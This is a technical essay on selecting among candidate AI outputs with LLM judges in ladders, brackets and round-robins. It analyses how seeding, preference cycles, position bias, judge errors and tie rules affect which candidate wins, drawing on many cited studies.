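Theorists generate head-to-head records at random to see how often weak candidates could win. In a common model, n candidates have a true order of strength, and in each pair the weaker one wins with the same small probability p. Each pair's result then stays fixed. Kim and colleagues prove that if p is at least a certain constant times (ln n)/n, every candidate, even the weakest, very probably has a seeding that makes it champion. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments*, prove the same when the probabilities differ from pair to pair, without assuming a true order.

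To win a bracket of n candidates, the weakest candidate must beat log₂ n opponents. If it has a probability p of upsetting each of the others, it would beat p(n − 1) of them on average. With 64 candidates and a 10% chance of an upset, it must beat six opponents and would beat 6.3 on average. With eight candidates, it must beat three but would beat only 0.7 on average, and it would beat three or more less than 3% of the time. Larger sets of candidates therefore give an organiser more room to choose the winner.

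These theorems are only a rough guide to AI outputs. Manurangsi and Suksompong's result first applies at 2,048 candidates because the constant in their proof is so large, although they expect that the constants in some of their related theorems could be improved. The theorems also concern only whether a winning seeding exists. With 64 candidates there are about 10^70 possible brackets, so a candidate that wins just a few of them has almost no chance in a random draw.

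### What a fixed bracket guarantees

A developer might instead fix the bracket before knowing anything about the candidates. Iglesias, Ince and Loh (2012) point out in *Computing with voting trees* that such a bracket, with n candidates, guarantees only that the champion beats at least log₂ n others. For any fixed bracket, there is a possible set of pairwise results in which the champion beats the opponents it meets and loses to everyone else. With 64 candidates, the champion could lose to 57 of the other 63, even though some candidate must beat at least 32.

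This worst case occurs only if the pairwise results line up with the candidates' positions in the bracket, so shuffling the candidates makes it very unlikely. In a random draw, a candidate that beats only six of the 63 others has less than a 10% chance of winning its first match.

Iglesias and colleagues also found fixed schedules that guarantee about √(2n) wins by letting each candidate start in many places. These schedules are only of theoretical interest, because the one for seven candidates has 150 starting places, while a full round-robin takes 21 matches.

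### Five seedings per problem

Guan and Du used real AI judges to measure the effect of seeding. In their method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, five copies of a language model judge each match. Each copy compares the two answers on one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and may abstain. The answer with more votes advances, and a random choice settles ties.

Guan and Du drew five random brackets of eight candidates for each problem. The candidates came from Gemini-3.1-Pro or GPT-5.2, and smaller models from the same families judged them. The table gives the average percentage of correct winners, along with the lowest and highest of the five results.

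| Test | Problems | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 150 | 98.1 (97.3–99.3) | 82.7 (80.7–84.0) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 93 | 55.3 (53.8–58.1) | 38.1 (36.6–40.9) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 300 | 49.8 (49.0–50.3) | 15.3 (14.3–16.0) |
| Chess validity (naming a legal move) | 300 | 98.3 (98.0–99.0) | 70.6 (68.7–71.3) |

Guan and Du consider these ranges small compared with the differences between selection methods. That is true for chess validity with GPT-5.2, where the range was under three points and their method beat the best alternative by eight. It is less true for HMMT, where the range with Gemini was 4.3 points, or four problems, as large as the method's lead over its rivals. With GPT-5.2, the HMMT range was larger than the lead, and the worst of the five results only matched the best rival.

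The ranges can also hide changes that cancel out. If changing the seeding gains five problems and loses five others, the score stays the same. At least four HMMT problems, and possibly more, had different outcomes under the best and worst seedings.

A bracket can have a stable score and still miss the best available answer. For chess validity with GPT-5.2, Guan and Du also ran all 28 comparisons for each problem and chose the candidate with the most wins. That choice was right 75.7% of the time, well above all five bracket results.

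### Same score, different winner

Guan and Du explain that the ranges are small because most problems have several correct candidates, so if a bad draw eliminates one, others remain in the bracket. Suppose six of eight solutions are correct and the judge always prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one. A correct solution can then lose only to another correct one, so the champion is correct under every seeding, even though five seedings could produce five different champions. In an AIME problem that Guan and Du illustrate, the only two correct solutions met in the final, so the score would have been the same whichever won.

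The average score also varies less across seedings when some problems have no correct candidates, because seeding can't change their scores. In a separate run using GPT-5.2 with 16 candidates per problem, 57% of HMMT problems had no correct candidates.

One test, which had no single right answer, asked for the best chess move, and a chess engine scored the resulting position by its advantage in pawns. Across the five seedings, Gemini's average score ranged from 0.133 to 0.206, a difference of about 40% of the mean. GPT-5.2's ranged from 1.98 to 2.10, a difference of about 6%. Seeding can therefore visibly affect the result when winners differ by degrees, as they would in essays or advice.

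Any correct solution will do for answering a test question, but the choice between correct solutions matters more in training because the model learns from the whole text, including its length, method and style. In another experiment, Guan and Du added a judge that preferred concise solutions and gave it three votes. From the same candidates as before, the brackets picked AIME solutions that were on average 13% shorter for Gemini and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2. Across both mathematics tests, accuracy never fell by more than three problems. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change, but a model trained on the winners might learn to write shorter solutions.

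Random seeding doesn't favor short or long answers, so it adds noise to the training targets rather than bias. Guan and Du report scores but not which candidates won, so we don't know how often a new seeding changed the chosen text. Repeating the test and recording the winner of each bracket would show this. They also didn't train a model on the winners.

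## How often AI judges produce cycles

If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same two candidates, entry order and seeding can change the winner only when the verdicts contain a cycle. The effect of order in practice therefore depends on how often judges produce cycles and whether those cycles include the best candidates. Most studies measure cycles using triples, or sets of three candidates. A triple is cyclic if each candidate beats one of the others and loses to the other.

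### Where cycles come from

Like a panel of voters with consistent rankings, a single judge that weighs several criteria can produce a cycle. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, give an example with three answers to an open-ended question:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Vividness | C | A | B |
| Richness | B | C | A |

Suppose the judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria. Then A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. The judge has applied its rule correctly each time, so repeating the comparisons would give the same cycle.

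A model may also apply different standards from one call to the next. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model's choices can come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, and pooling them can produce cycles. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts helps against random error but may not remove such a cycle.

Random error produces cycles even when there is a true ranking. Suppose the true order is x, y, z, and the judge gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle arises if the judge is wrong only about x and z, or if it is right about x and z but wrong about both other pairs:

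```
P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)
```

A judge that is wrong 5% of the time produces cycles in just under 5% of triples, and one that chooses at random produces them in 25%. Real judges err more often on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three candidates with evenly spaced scores form a cycle 2.8% of the time when neighboring scores are two points apart and 12.7% of the time when they are one point apart.

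People make random errors too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Someone with a fixed ranking who got one verdict in five wrong at random would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, and 16% of their triples would be cyclic. This conversion is rough because the study didn't count cycles and some participants may have changed their minds.

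The remaining source of cycles is slot bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first answer shown whenever two are about equally good, and answers A, B and C are all about equally good. If a program shows the judge A then B, B then C, and C then A, its verdicts form a cycle. If the program always shows candidates in list order, the same judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. This ranking is consistent but only reflects the list order, so a lack of cycles doesn't show that a judge can tell which answers are better.

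### Counting cyclic triples

Eight candidates form 56 triples. If each verdict were a coin flip, 14 of those triples would be cyclic on average. If 5% of triples are cyclic, that is about three per prompt.

Nobody has to inspect the triples one by one. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith that needs only the number of wins of each candidate, written sᵢ:

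```
cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2
```

The first term counts all the triples. In every triple that isn't cyclic, exactly one candidate beats both others, and a candidate with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. The four candidates in the earlier voting example had 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so two of their four triples were cyclic. With eight candidates, at most 20 of the 56 triples can be cyclic.

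The coin-flip benchmark of a quarter applies only when the judge must pick a winner. If ties are possible, three matches can end in 27 ways, and 14 of these fit no ranking, even one that allows ties. Only two of the 14 are cycles. The others include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, which can be reasonable if the first two differences are too small to notice. Studies often count all 14 as "non-transitive", so their rates can be much higher than the rate of true cycles.

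### Rates with and without ties

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval, a collection of about 800 instructions with answers from many models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged three models' answers to each instruction, two at a time. The researchers averaged the judge's probability of preferring a given answer across the two display orders, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. The table gives the percentage of instructions with non-transitive verdicts, with the percentage without this tie band in brackets. Almost all the non-transitive verdicts counted in the bracketed figures are true cycles.

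| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0 (0.3) | 21.4 (1.1) |
| Best one well ahead, other two similar | 6.0 (1.2) | 22.5 (0.3) |
| Best two similar, third well behind | 4.0 (1.0) | 22.9 (1.9) |
| All similar | 8.5 (2.9) | 20.9 (2.0) |

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models it judged were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's non-transitivity hardly varied, apparently because it could barely tell the answers apart. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences depended on the order in which the answers were shown.

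Showing each pair in both orders, instead of assigning slots at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction when the models being compared were similar. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's, since averaging two opposite verdicts often gives a tie. Xu and colleagues conclude that slot bias isn't the only cause, because some non-transitive verdicts didn't depend on display order. But in the test with similar models, the verdicts were non-transitive on only one of the 217 instructions where all three preferences stayed the same when the order was swapped, compared with 67 of the roughly 590 others. The effects of close candidates and slot bias are hard to separate here, because display order matters most when the candidates are close.

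Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing made its verdicts less dependent on display order, but raised the number of instructions with non-transitive verdicts in the same test from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist reduced the number only slightly, from 68 to 64.

When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models. Averaging helps with leaderboards, for which they also propose a Swiss-style format called SWIM. Ladders and brackets don't benefit because they pick a separate winner for every prompt.

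### Cycles as connected groups

Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 68% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, but it is a share of responses rather than of triples. They also used AlpacaEval, showed each pair in both orders and treated contradictory verdicts as ties. They then looked for strongly connected components, groups in which every member has a chain of wins or ties to every other. They found that 68% of responses were in components with at least three members and at least one comparison that wasn't a tie.

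A single tie can create a large component. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it ties the best with the worst. All seven then belong to one component, because the tie leads from the bottom of the ranking back to the top. The measure is 100%, although the judgments contain no true cycle.

Yu and colleagues used these components to clean the data for training new judges. Within each component, they ranked the responses by their results and discarded the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, keeping about 80% of the data. When they trained a small Qwen model on the cleaned data instead of the full set, the average share of responses in components fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Discarding a random 20% had no comparable effect on consistency. The filter raised agreement with human choices only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

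### Newer measurements

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The judges had to choose a winner, so the coin-flip benchmark applies. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, or about 0.4 to 2.3 of the 56 triples for each document.

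Cycle rates varied widely around these averages from document to document. Between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one cyclic triple. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic when Mistral-Small judged coherence, more than coin flips would produce on average. A developer who checks only the average could miss the few prompts where order matters most.

By contrast, Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found almost no true cycles with six small judges, including GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The judges compared 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays. A verdict counted as a tie if it changed when the texts swapped places. Between 4% and 29% of triples were still non-transitive, nearly always because two pairs tied and the third did not.

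Every knockout match must have a winner, and breaking ties at random turns some triples with ties into cycles. If A beats C and B ties with both, one of the four ways to break the ties creates a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and A and C tie, one of the two ways to break the tie does. When GPT-5.4-nano judged the essays, 10.7% of triples fit the first pattern and 4.9% fit the second. Random tie-breaking would therefore make at least 5% of triples cyclic, although the published rate of true cycles is zero.

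### Which cycles change the winner

Cycles among the candidates below a Condorcet winner never change who wins. With eight candidates, the seven losers could form as many as 14 cyclic triples, which is the average number for eight candidates when coin flips decide every comparison. Even then, the order of comparisons would not affect the winner. But a record with only one cyclic triple can have three possible winners, depending on the order, if the three candidates in it beat all the rest.

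Suppose, as a simple model, that eight candidates have a true order, the judge is equally likely to be wrong about any pair, and each verdict stays fixed. The following table shows how often no candidate would beat all seven others, in which case entry order could change the winner of a ladder.

| Cyclic triples | Average number out of 56 | Wrong verdicts | Prompts where order could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
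| 1% | 0.6 | 1.0% | 6% |
| 5% | 2.8 | 5.3% | 28% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 11.3% | 50% |
| 25% | 14 | 50% | 94% |

Even a rate that sounds low can thus let order affect more than a quarter of the winners. The true figure could be higher or lower, because real errors cluster among candidates of similar quality. When one answer is clearly best, the judge will rarely reject it, so most cycles will be among lower-ranked answers. Cycles will often include the top answers when several good ones are nearly tied for first.

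Candidate order has more chances to affect the outcome in larger sets. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, and found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the sets grew. In their comparison case, a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, the share falls. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, which keeps the expected share constant whatever causes the cycles.

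The same reasoning applies to independent samples from a language model. If 5% of triples are cyclic among eight samples, we should expect 5% among 64, as long as the judge compares them in the same way. In the simple model above, order could then matter for 97% of prompts instead of 28%. The 97% figure is probably too high, since a judge is unlikely to confuse the best of 64 answers with the worst as often as with the second best.

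### Samples from a single model

Most of these rates come from comparing different models or different human writers, whose texts can vary widely in quality. A developer choosing training data usually compares several answers from the same model. These may be nearly identical, which makes random error and slot bias more likely. On the reading passages, for example, Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in order for 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in quality and only 66% of the closest pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, also says that cycles occur mainly among similar prompts and responses.

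Other effects make cycles less likely. Answers from one model tend to share a style, which leaves fewer conflicts between criteria such as rigour and vividness. If the judge can declare ties, it may call near-copies equal instead of ranking them in a cycle. Cycles could therefore be more or less common among one model's samples than among samples from different models.

Guan and Du measured how often AI judges' preferences were transitive, using eight samples from one model for each problem. Among their single-aspect judges, the share of transitive triples ranged from 89.2% for GPT-5-mini on edge cases to 97.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash on logical soundness. On average, between one and six of the 56 triples per problem were therefore non-transitive. Some of these failures may occur because Guan and Du choose randomly when a judge contradicts itself.

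The bracket's own verdicts may form cycles at a different rate, because five aspects vote on each match. Voting can cancel random errors, but it can also create cycles when each aspect ranks the candidates consistently, as in the table of rigour, vividness and richness. The rates also come from problems in mathematics, chess and multiple-choice questions, so they may differ for essays or advice.

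A developer can measure how often candidate order could change the winner by running all 28 comparisons on a sample of prompts and counting each candidate's wins. The formula above then gives the number of cyclic triples. If one candidate wins all seven of its comparisons, order could not have mattered. One could calculate how often this happens from Guan and Du's full set of chess comparisons, but they didn't report it.

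## How judge errors and slot bias build up over a series of matches

If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, entry order can change the winner even when the candidates have a clear true ranking with no cycles. Early entrants in a ladder have to win more matches, so a mistake is more likely to eliminate them.

### Surviving more matches

Suppose one candidate is the best, and the judge prefers it to any rival with probability p, independently in each match. If it enters a ladder of n candidates first, it must win n − 1 matches. If it enters in place k, where k is at least 2, it must beat the incumbent and then each of the n − k candidates that enter later. Its chance of winning is therefore:

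```
Ladder, entering first:        p^(n − 1)
Ladder, entering in place k:   p^(n − k + 1)
Balanced bracket:              p^(log₂ n)
```

With eight candidates and a judge that is right 80% of the time, the best candidate's chances in a ladder are:

| Place of entry | Wins needed | Chance of winning the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1st or 2nd | 7 | 21% |
| 3rd | 6 | 26% |
| 4th | 5 | 33% |
| 5th | 4 | 41% |
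| 6th | 3 | 51% |
| 7th | 2 | 64% |
| 8th | 1 | 80% |

If the developer shuffles the candidates, the best one wins a ladder 42% of the time. It wins a bracket 51% of the time from any starting position, because it always needs three wins. The gap widens with more candidates. With 64, the best candidate wins a shuffled ladder 6% of the time and a bracket 26% of the time, although it would still win 80% of the ladders it entered last.

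An accuracy of 80% is realistic. In Guan and Du's experiments, panels of five aspect judges preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one in 78% to 92% of matches, depending on the test and the model that wrote the solutions. At these rates, if only one of eight solutions were correct, it would win a bracket 48% to 79% of the time. It would win a ladder 18% to 57% of the time if it entered first, and 78% to 92% if it entered last. The true figures may be lower, since a problem that seven of eight attempts get wrong is probably hard to judge too.

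### When a judge repeats its mistakes

The formulas assume that mistakes are independent, but a judge's mistakes about one candidate often have a common cause. A judge biased against long answers, for example, may reject a long one whatever it is compared with. In the extreme case, the judge picks the best candidate in all of its matches on 80% of prompts and in none of them on the other 20%. The best candidate then wins the series on 80% of prompts, whatever its place in the order.

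Reality probably lies between these extremes. Suppose the judge is always right on half the prompts and right 60% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 80%. The best candidate now wins 51% of the time when it enters first, up from 21%, and still wins 80% of the time when it enters last. For a given average accuracy, order matters less when the judge's mistakes have a common cause.

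Mistakes that a judge repeats from call to call are also harder to correct. If a judge that is right 80% of the time made independent mistakes on each call, the majority of five calls would be right 94% of the time, and a best candidate that entered first would win 66% of ladders. When Guan and Du asked a general question about which solution was better, using five calls per match instead of one raised the share of correct winners by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points across four tests and two models. Asking about five different aspects raised it by 2.7 to 16 points, which suggests that the repeated calls shared many of their mistakes.

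*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined 21 AI judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest slot bias, even though both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts when asked again. Repeating a question in the same display order would mostly repeat the bias.

### Slot bias in a ladder

Slot bias can build up because it pushes many matches in the same direction. Take a ladder that always shows the incumbent first, and suppose that all the candidates are equally good. Let b be the probability that the judge picks the first slot. The first entrant stays in that slot for as long as it survives. Every other entrant must win once from the second slot and then defend its place from the first:

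```
First entrant wins:     b^(n − 1)
Entrant k wins:         (1 − b) × b^(n − k)     for k ≥ 2
```

Before any correction, the rate at which Guan and Du's judges picked the first slot ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 across 15 combinations of test and model. The table shows each entrant's chance of winning a ladder of eight at those two rates, with no bias, and with a stronger bias.

| Place of entry | b = 0.32 | b = 0.50 | b = 0.68 | b = 0.80 |
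|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.03% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 21.0% |
| 2nd | 0.07% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 3rd | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| 4th | 0.7% | 3.1% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| 5th | 2.2% | 6.3% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| 6th | 7.0% | 12.5% | 14.8% | 12.8% |
| 7th | 21.8% | 25.0% | 21.8% | 16.0% |
| 8th | 68.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |

A bias towards the second slot adds to the advantage of entering late. At b = 0.32, the first four entrants together win about 1% of the time. That advantage shrinks if the judge favours the first slot, so at b = 0.68 the entrants' chances are more even than with an unbiased judge. The first entrant is more likely to win than the last only when b⁷ exceeds 1 − b, which requires b to be above about 0.8.

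Overall first-slot rates like these tend to understate b, because real candidates differ in quality. A clearly better candidate wins from either slot, which pulls the overall rate towards 50%. If a judge decided 60% of pairs on merit and always picked the first slot for the other 40%, its first-slot rate would be 70%, but b would be 1 for equal candidates.

### How strong slot bias is

Researchers usually test for slot bias by showing each pair twice, with the positions swapped. A judge that must choose will pick the same candidate both times, the first slot both times, or the second slot both times. If F and S are the shares of pairs where it picks the first or second slot both times, then

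```
first-slot rate = 1/2 + (F − S)/2
```

A judge can therefore change its verdict often and still have a first-slot rate near 50%, if its changes go equally in both directions.

Norman and colleagues measured the first-slot rates of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. The rates differed from 50% by anywhere from 0.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19.2 points (Qwen 3 8B), and for 13 judges the difference was at most 5 points. Newer models were not always closer to 50%. The difference was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, released a month later, and 4.5 for the much older GPT-4o.

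A larger collection comes from Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, who gathered more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three sets of chatbot answers, showing every pair in both orders. They added a slot term to the Bradley–Terry model. For a given judge,

```
log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + c     if A appears first
                          s(A) − s(B) − c     if B appears first
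```

where c is positive for a judge that favours the first slot. The fitted values varied widely among the judges, in both size and direction. Cai and colleagues then took five order-sensitive judges and kept nearly all of their verdicts from one display order only. Models that ignored the slot became much worse at predicting human choices, while those with the slot term stayed stable. Leaving the term out can also make a judge seem less able to tell good answers from bad. In a calculation in *OSCAR* (2026), a judge with a true sensitivity to quality of 1 appears to have a sensitivity of 0.53.

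The layout of the prompt can change which slot a judge favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare AI-written summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second slot when the article came after the summaries and strongly favoured the first when the article came before them. So moving the article could turn a ladder that favours challengers into one that favours incumbents.

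Which slot a judge favors can also depend on the texts. Brocai and Becker found that when GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after a swap, it had first picked the first slot 97% of the time for reading passages but only 3% of the time for student essays. In Guan and Du's lowest and highest results, the judges both ran on GPT-5-mini and compared solutions to the same set of competition problems. They picked the first slot 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the solutions and 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had.

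A judge with little slot bias on one task can have much more on another. On MT-Bench, the first-slot rates of GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both within 5 points of 50%. But *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o-mini judged one set of long texts in both orders, it picked the same slot both times for 78.7% of pairs. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot both times in 794 of its 908 order-dependent results.

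Slot bias can be very strong among candidates of similar quality. On Brocai and Becker's most closely matched reading passages, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict after the order was swapped for only 9% of pairs, and nearly always picked the first slot for the rest. It therefore chose the first slot about 95% of the time across all these pairs. With b = 0.95, the first entrant would win a ladder of eight equal candidates 70% of the time. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) compared two coding agents of very different ability, and all five of its measures favoured the same agent after the swap.

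Slot bias has also turned up in AI labels made for training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and reports how often each picked the same slot after the two answers were swapped. The largest did so for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases the largest model nearly always picked the first slot, which gives it a first-slot rate of about 58% across all pairs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found a bias toward the second slot. Moving the answer that people had chosen from the first slot to the second raised agreement between the AI and human labels from 63.0% to 69.3%, which corresponds to a first-slot rate of about 47%.

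### Slot bias in brackets and round-robins

A balanced bracket gives late entrants no advantage, but slot bias can still build up over its rounds. Suppose the judge picks the first-shown of two equal candidates with probability b, and the program always shows the earlier-listed candidate first. Among eight equal candidates, the first in the list then wins the bracket with probability b³ and the last with probability (1 − b)³. At b = 0.68, these chances are 31% and 3% instead of 12.5% each.

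Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured this effect in a round-robin used to select training data. Their judges compared every pair of answers to a prompt once, in list order, so the first answer in the list was always in the first slot and the last was always in the second. List order was almost unrelated to quality, so without slot bias the first and last of four answers should each have won about 25% of the time. Instead, DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the last one 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron-3-Nano selected the first one 67.5% of the time.

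Gondara and colleagues also asked the judges to compare an answer with itself. DeepSeek correctly called this a tie 95.8% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise tended to favour the first slot. This test can miss a bias that appears only when the answers differ. For example, DeepSeek favoured the second slot in a swap test with different answers.

### Human raters

People seem to have a weaker slot bias than many AI judges. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human raters preferred the second answer 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which could explain some of this gap. If the whole gap were bias, b would be about 0.47, and the last entrant's chance of winning a ladder of equal candidates would rise only from 50% to 53%.

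Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, review evidence that people also judge an item partly by contrast with what they have already seen, in settings such as court sentencing, speed dating and talent shows. In one study, evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better. A person who judges a whole ladder repeatedly sees a strong incumbent, so similar effects are plausible, but these studies didn't test ladders.

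### Judging each pair in both display orders

Even if the developer shuffles the candidates before a ladder, the judge favours one slot in every match, which changes how often the best candidate wins. The table uses Cai and colleagues' formula for a ladder of eight candidates in which the judge sees the incumbent first. Without slot bias, the judge would prefer the best candidate to any rival 80% of the time.

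| Judge's choice between equal candidates | Best wins if it enters first | Best wins if it enters last | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slot bias | 21% | 80% | 42% |
| First slot 68% of the time | 46% | 65% | 48% |
| Second slot 68% of the time | 5% | 89% | 31% |

A bias towards the second slot does harm because the best candidate may have to win many comparisons from the first slot. A moderate bias towards the first slot helps by protecting the best candidate once it has taken the lead, but a strong one does harm by protecting whichever candidate was leading before it. At b = 0.9 the average falls to 35%, and a judge that always picked the first slot would choose the best candidate only when it entered first, one time in eight.

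A developer can stop the ladder from favouring incumbents or challengers by having the judge compare each pair in both display orders and treating the two verdicts alike. Equally good candidates then have equal chances in each match. The best candidate still needs more wins if it enters early, so entering late remains an advantage.

Asking twice also doesn't make a biased judge as accurate as an unbiased one. If a coin toss settles conflicting verdicts, which is only one possible rule, a candidate's chance of winning is the average of its chances in the two slots. The best candidate's chance in each match would then be 77% rather than 80% for the judges with a 68% bias in the table, and only 58% for a judge with a 95% bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes this effect as compression towards 50%.

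A single call with randomly assigned slots gives exactly the same chances as two calls with a coin toss, using half the compute. The second call is useful because it shows which verdicts depend on the display order, and there may be many. In the worst cases in Zarei and colleagues' study, a judge gave consistent verdicts on all three pairs in only 117 to 161 of 800 triples. A developer who keeps both verdicts should count them as one match, since *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) warns that treating them as independent doubles the apparent sample size.

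Another approach is to estimate the bias and correct for it. Cai and colleagues prove when the results contain enough information to estimate it. Suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and A with C, always showing the earlier letter first. In their formula, adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third cancels the scores and leaves only the bias, c. One verdict per pair is far too little to estimate log-odds well, but a large set of such comparisons can reveal the bias even if no pair appears in both orders.

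The record of a single ladder or bracket can't reveal slot bias, even if the judge repeats each match many times in the same display order. Each match eliminates a candidate, so the pairs never form a loop such as A against B, B against C and C against A. If the first entrant wins every match, it may be the best candidate, or the judge may favour the first slot.

A developer who shuffles the candidates can avoid this problem by looking only at the first match of each ladder. Those two candidates are in random order, so over many prompts an unbiased judge should pick the first slot half the time. Later matches don't work for this test because an incumbent has already won at least once and should win more than half the time even without bias.

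Swapping or shuffling the candidates doesn't help with a bias toward a feature of the answers themselves, such as their length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate this kind of preference from quality without a further assumption. Among the 15 judges in its tests, cheap models strongly preferred longer answers, while the most advanced models had no such preference.

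## What tie rules decide

A knockout match must send one candidate forward even when the judge has no preference. Such ties are common among similar outputs, and the tie rule then determines which output wins.

Sometimes nobody has chosen the tie rule deliberately. The ladder program shown earlier replaces the incumbent only if the judge returns 2. If a developer also let the judge return "tie" and changed nothing else, the program would keep the incumbent after every tie. Python's built-in `max` function similarly returns the first item when several are equally large.

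### Where ties come from

The simplest tie is one that the judge declares. Guan and Du let their judges answer "no preference" because two solutions may be equally right or equally wrong, and forcing a choice between them would add noise.

A panel can also split its votes equally, even if it has an odd number of members. One of Guan and Du's five judges may abstain and leave the others divided two against two. Guan and Du don't report how often this happened. If each judge abstained one time in five and otherwise chose at random, 18% of matches would end in a tie.

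Coarse scores produce many more ties. When Landesberg had GPT-5 mark four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, it used about 20 distinct marks and tied 66.5% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top mark. The reference labels tied on only 16.1% of pairs, so most of the ties came from the judge. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the most lenient of its judges consistently gave all ten responses to a prompt the same high mark on a five-point scale.

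A judge may reverse its verdict when the candidates swap places, and many developers count this as a tie. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had two sizes of Google's Gemma-4 model compare 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders. The judges could declare ties but seldom did, and most of their undecided pairs were reversals.

| Type of tie | Judge | Share of pairs |
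|---|---|---|
| Equal marks, different models and prompts | GPT-5 | 66.5% |
| Equal marks, four answers from one model (24 prompts) | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% |
| Declared tie in a direct comparison | GPT-5 | 3.9% |
| Declared tie in a direct comparison | Gemma-4 4B | 3.6% |
| Declared tie in a direct comparison | Gemma-4 31B | 0.4% |
| Reversed verdict | Gemma-4 4B | 29.9% |
| Reversed verdict | Gemma-4 31B | 10.3% |

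A reversal doesn't always mean that the candidates are close. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues sorted pairs of arguments by how far apart people had rated them. The larger judge reversed itself on 16.6% of the closest pairs and 2.6% of the pairs rated furthest apart. The smaller judge did so on 35.1% and 22.7%, so its reversals are much weaker evidence that two arguments are equally good.

When ties are forbidden, slot bias can act as the tie rule. A judge that finds two outputs equally good may pick the one in the slot it favours, which in a ladder can decide every such comparison for the incumbent or for the challenger.

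### Eight equally good candidates

The effect of a tie rule is easiest to see when all eight candidates are equally good and the judge declares a tie in every match.

| Format and tie rule | Chance that the first candidate wins | Chance that the last candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, incumbent survives | 100% | 0% |
| Ladder, challenger advances | 0% | 100% |
| Ladder, coin flip | 1 in 128 | 1 in 2 |
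| Bracket, coin flip | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |

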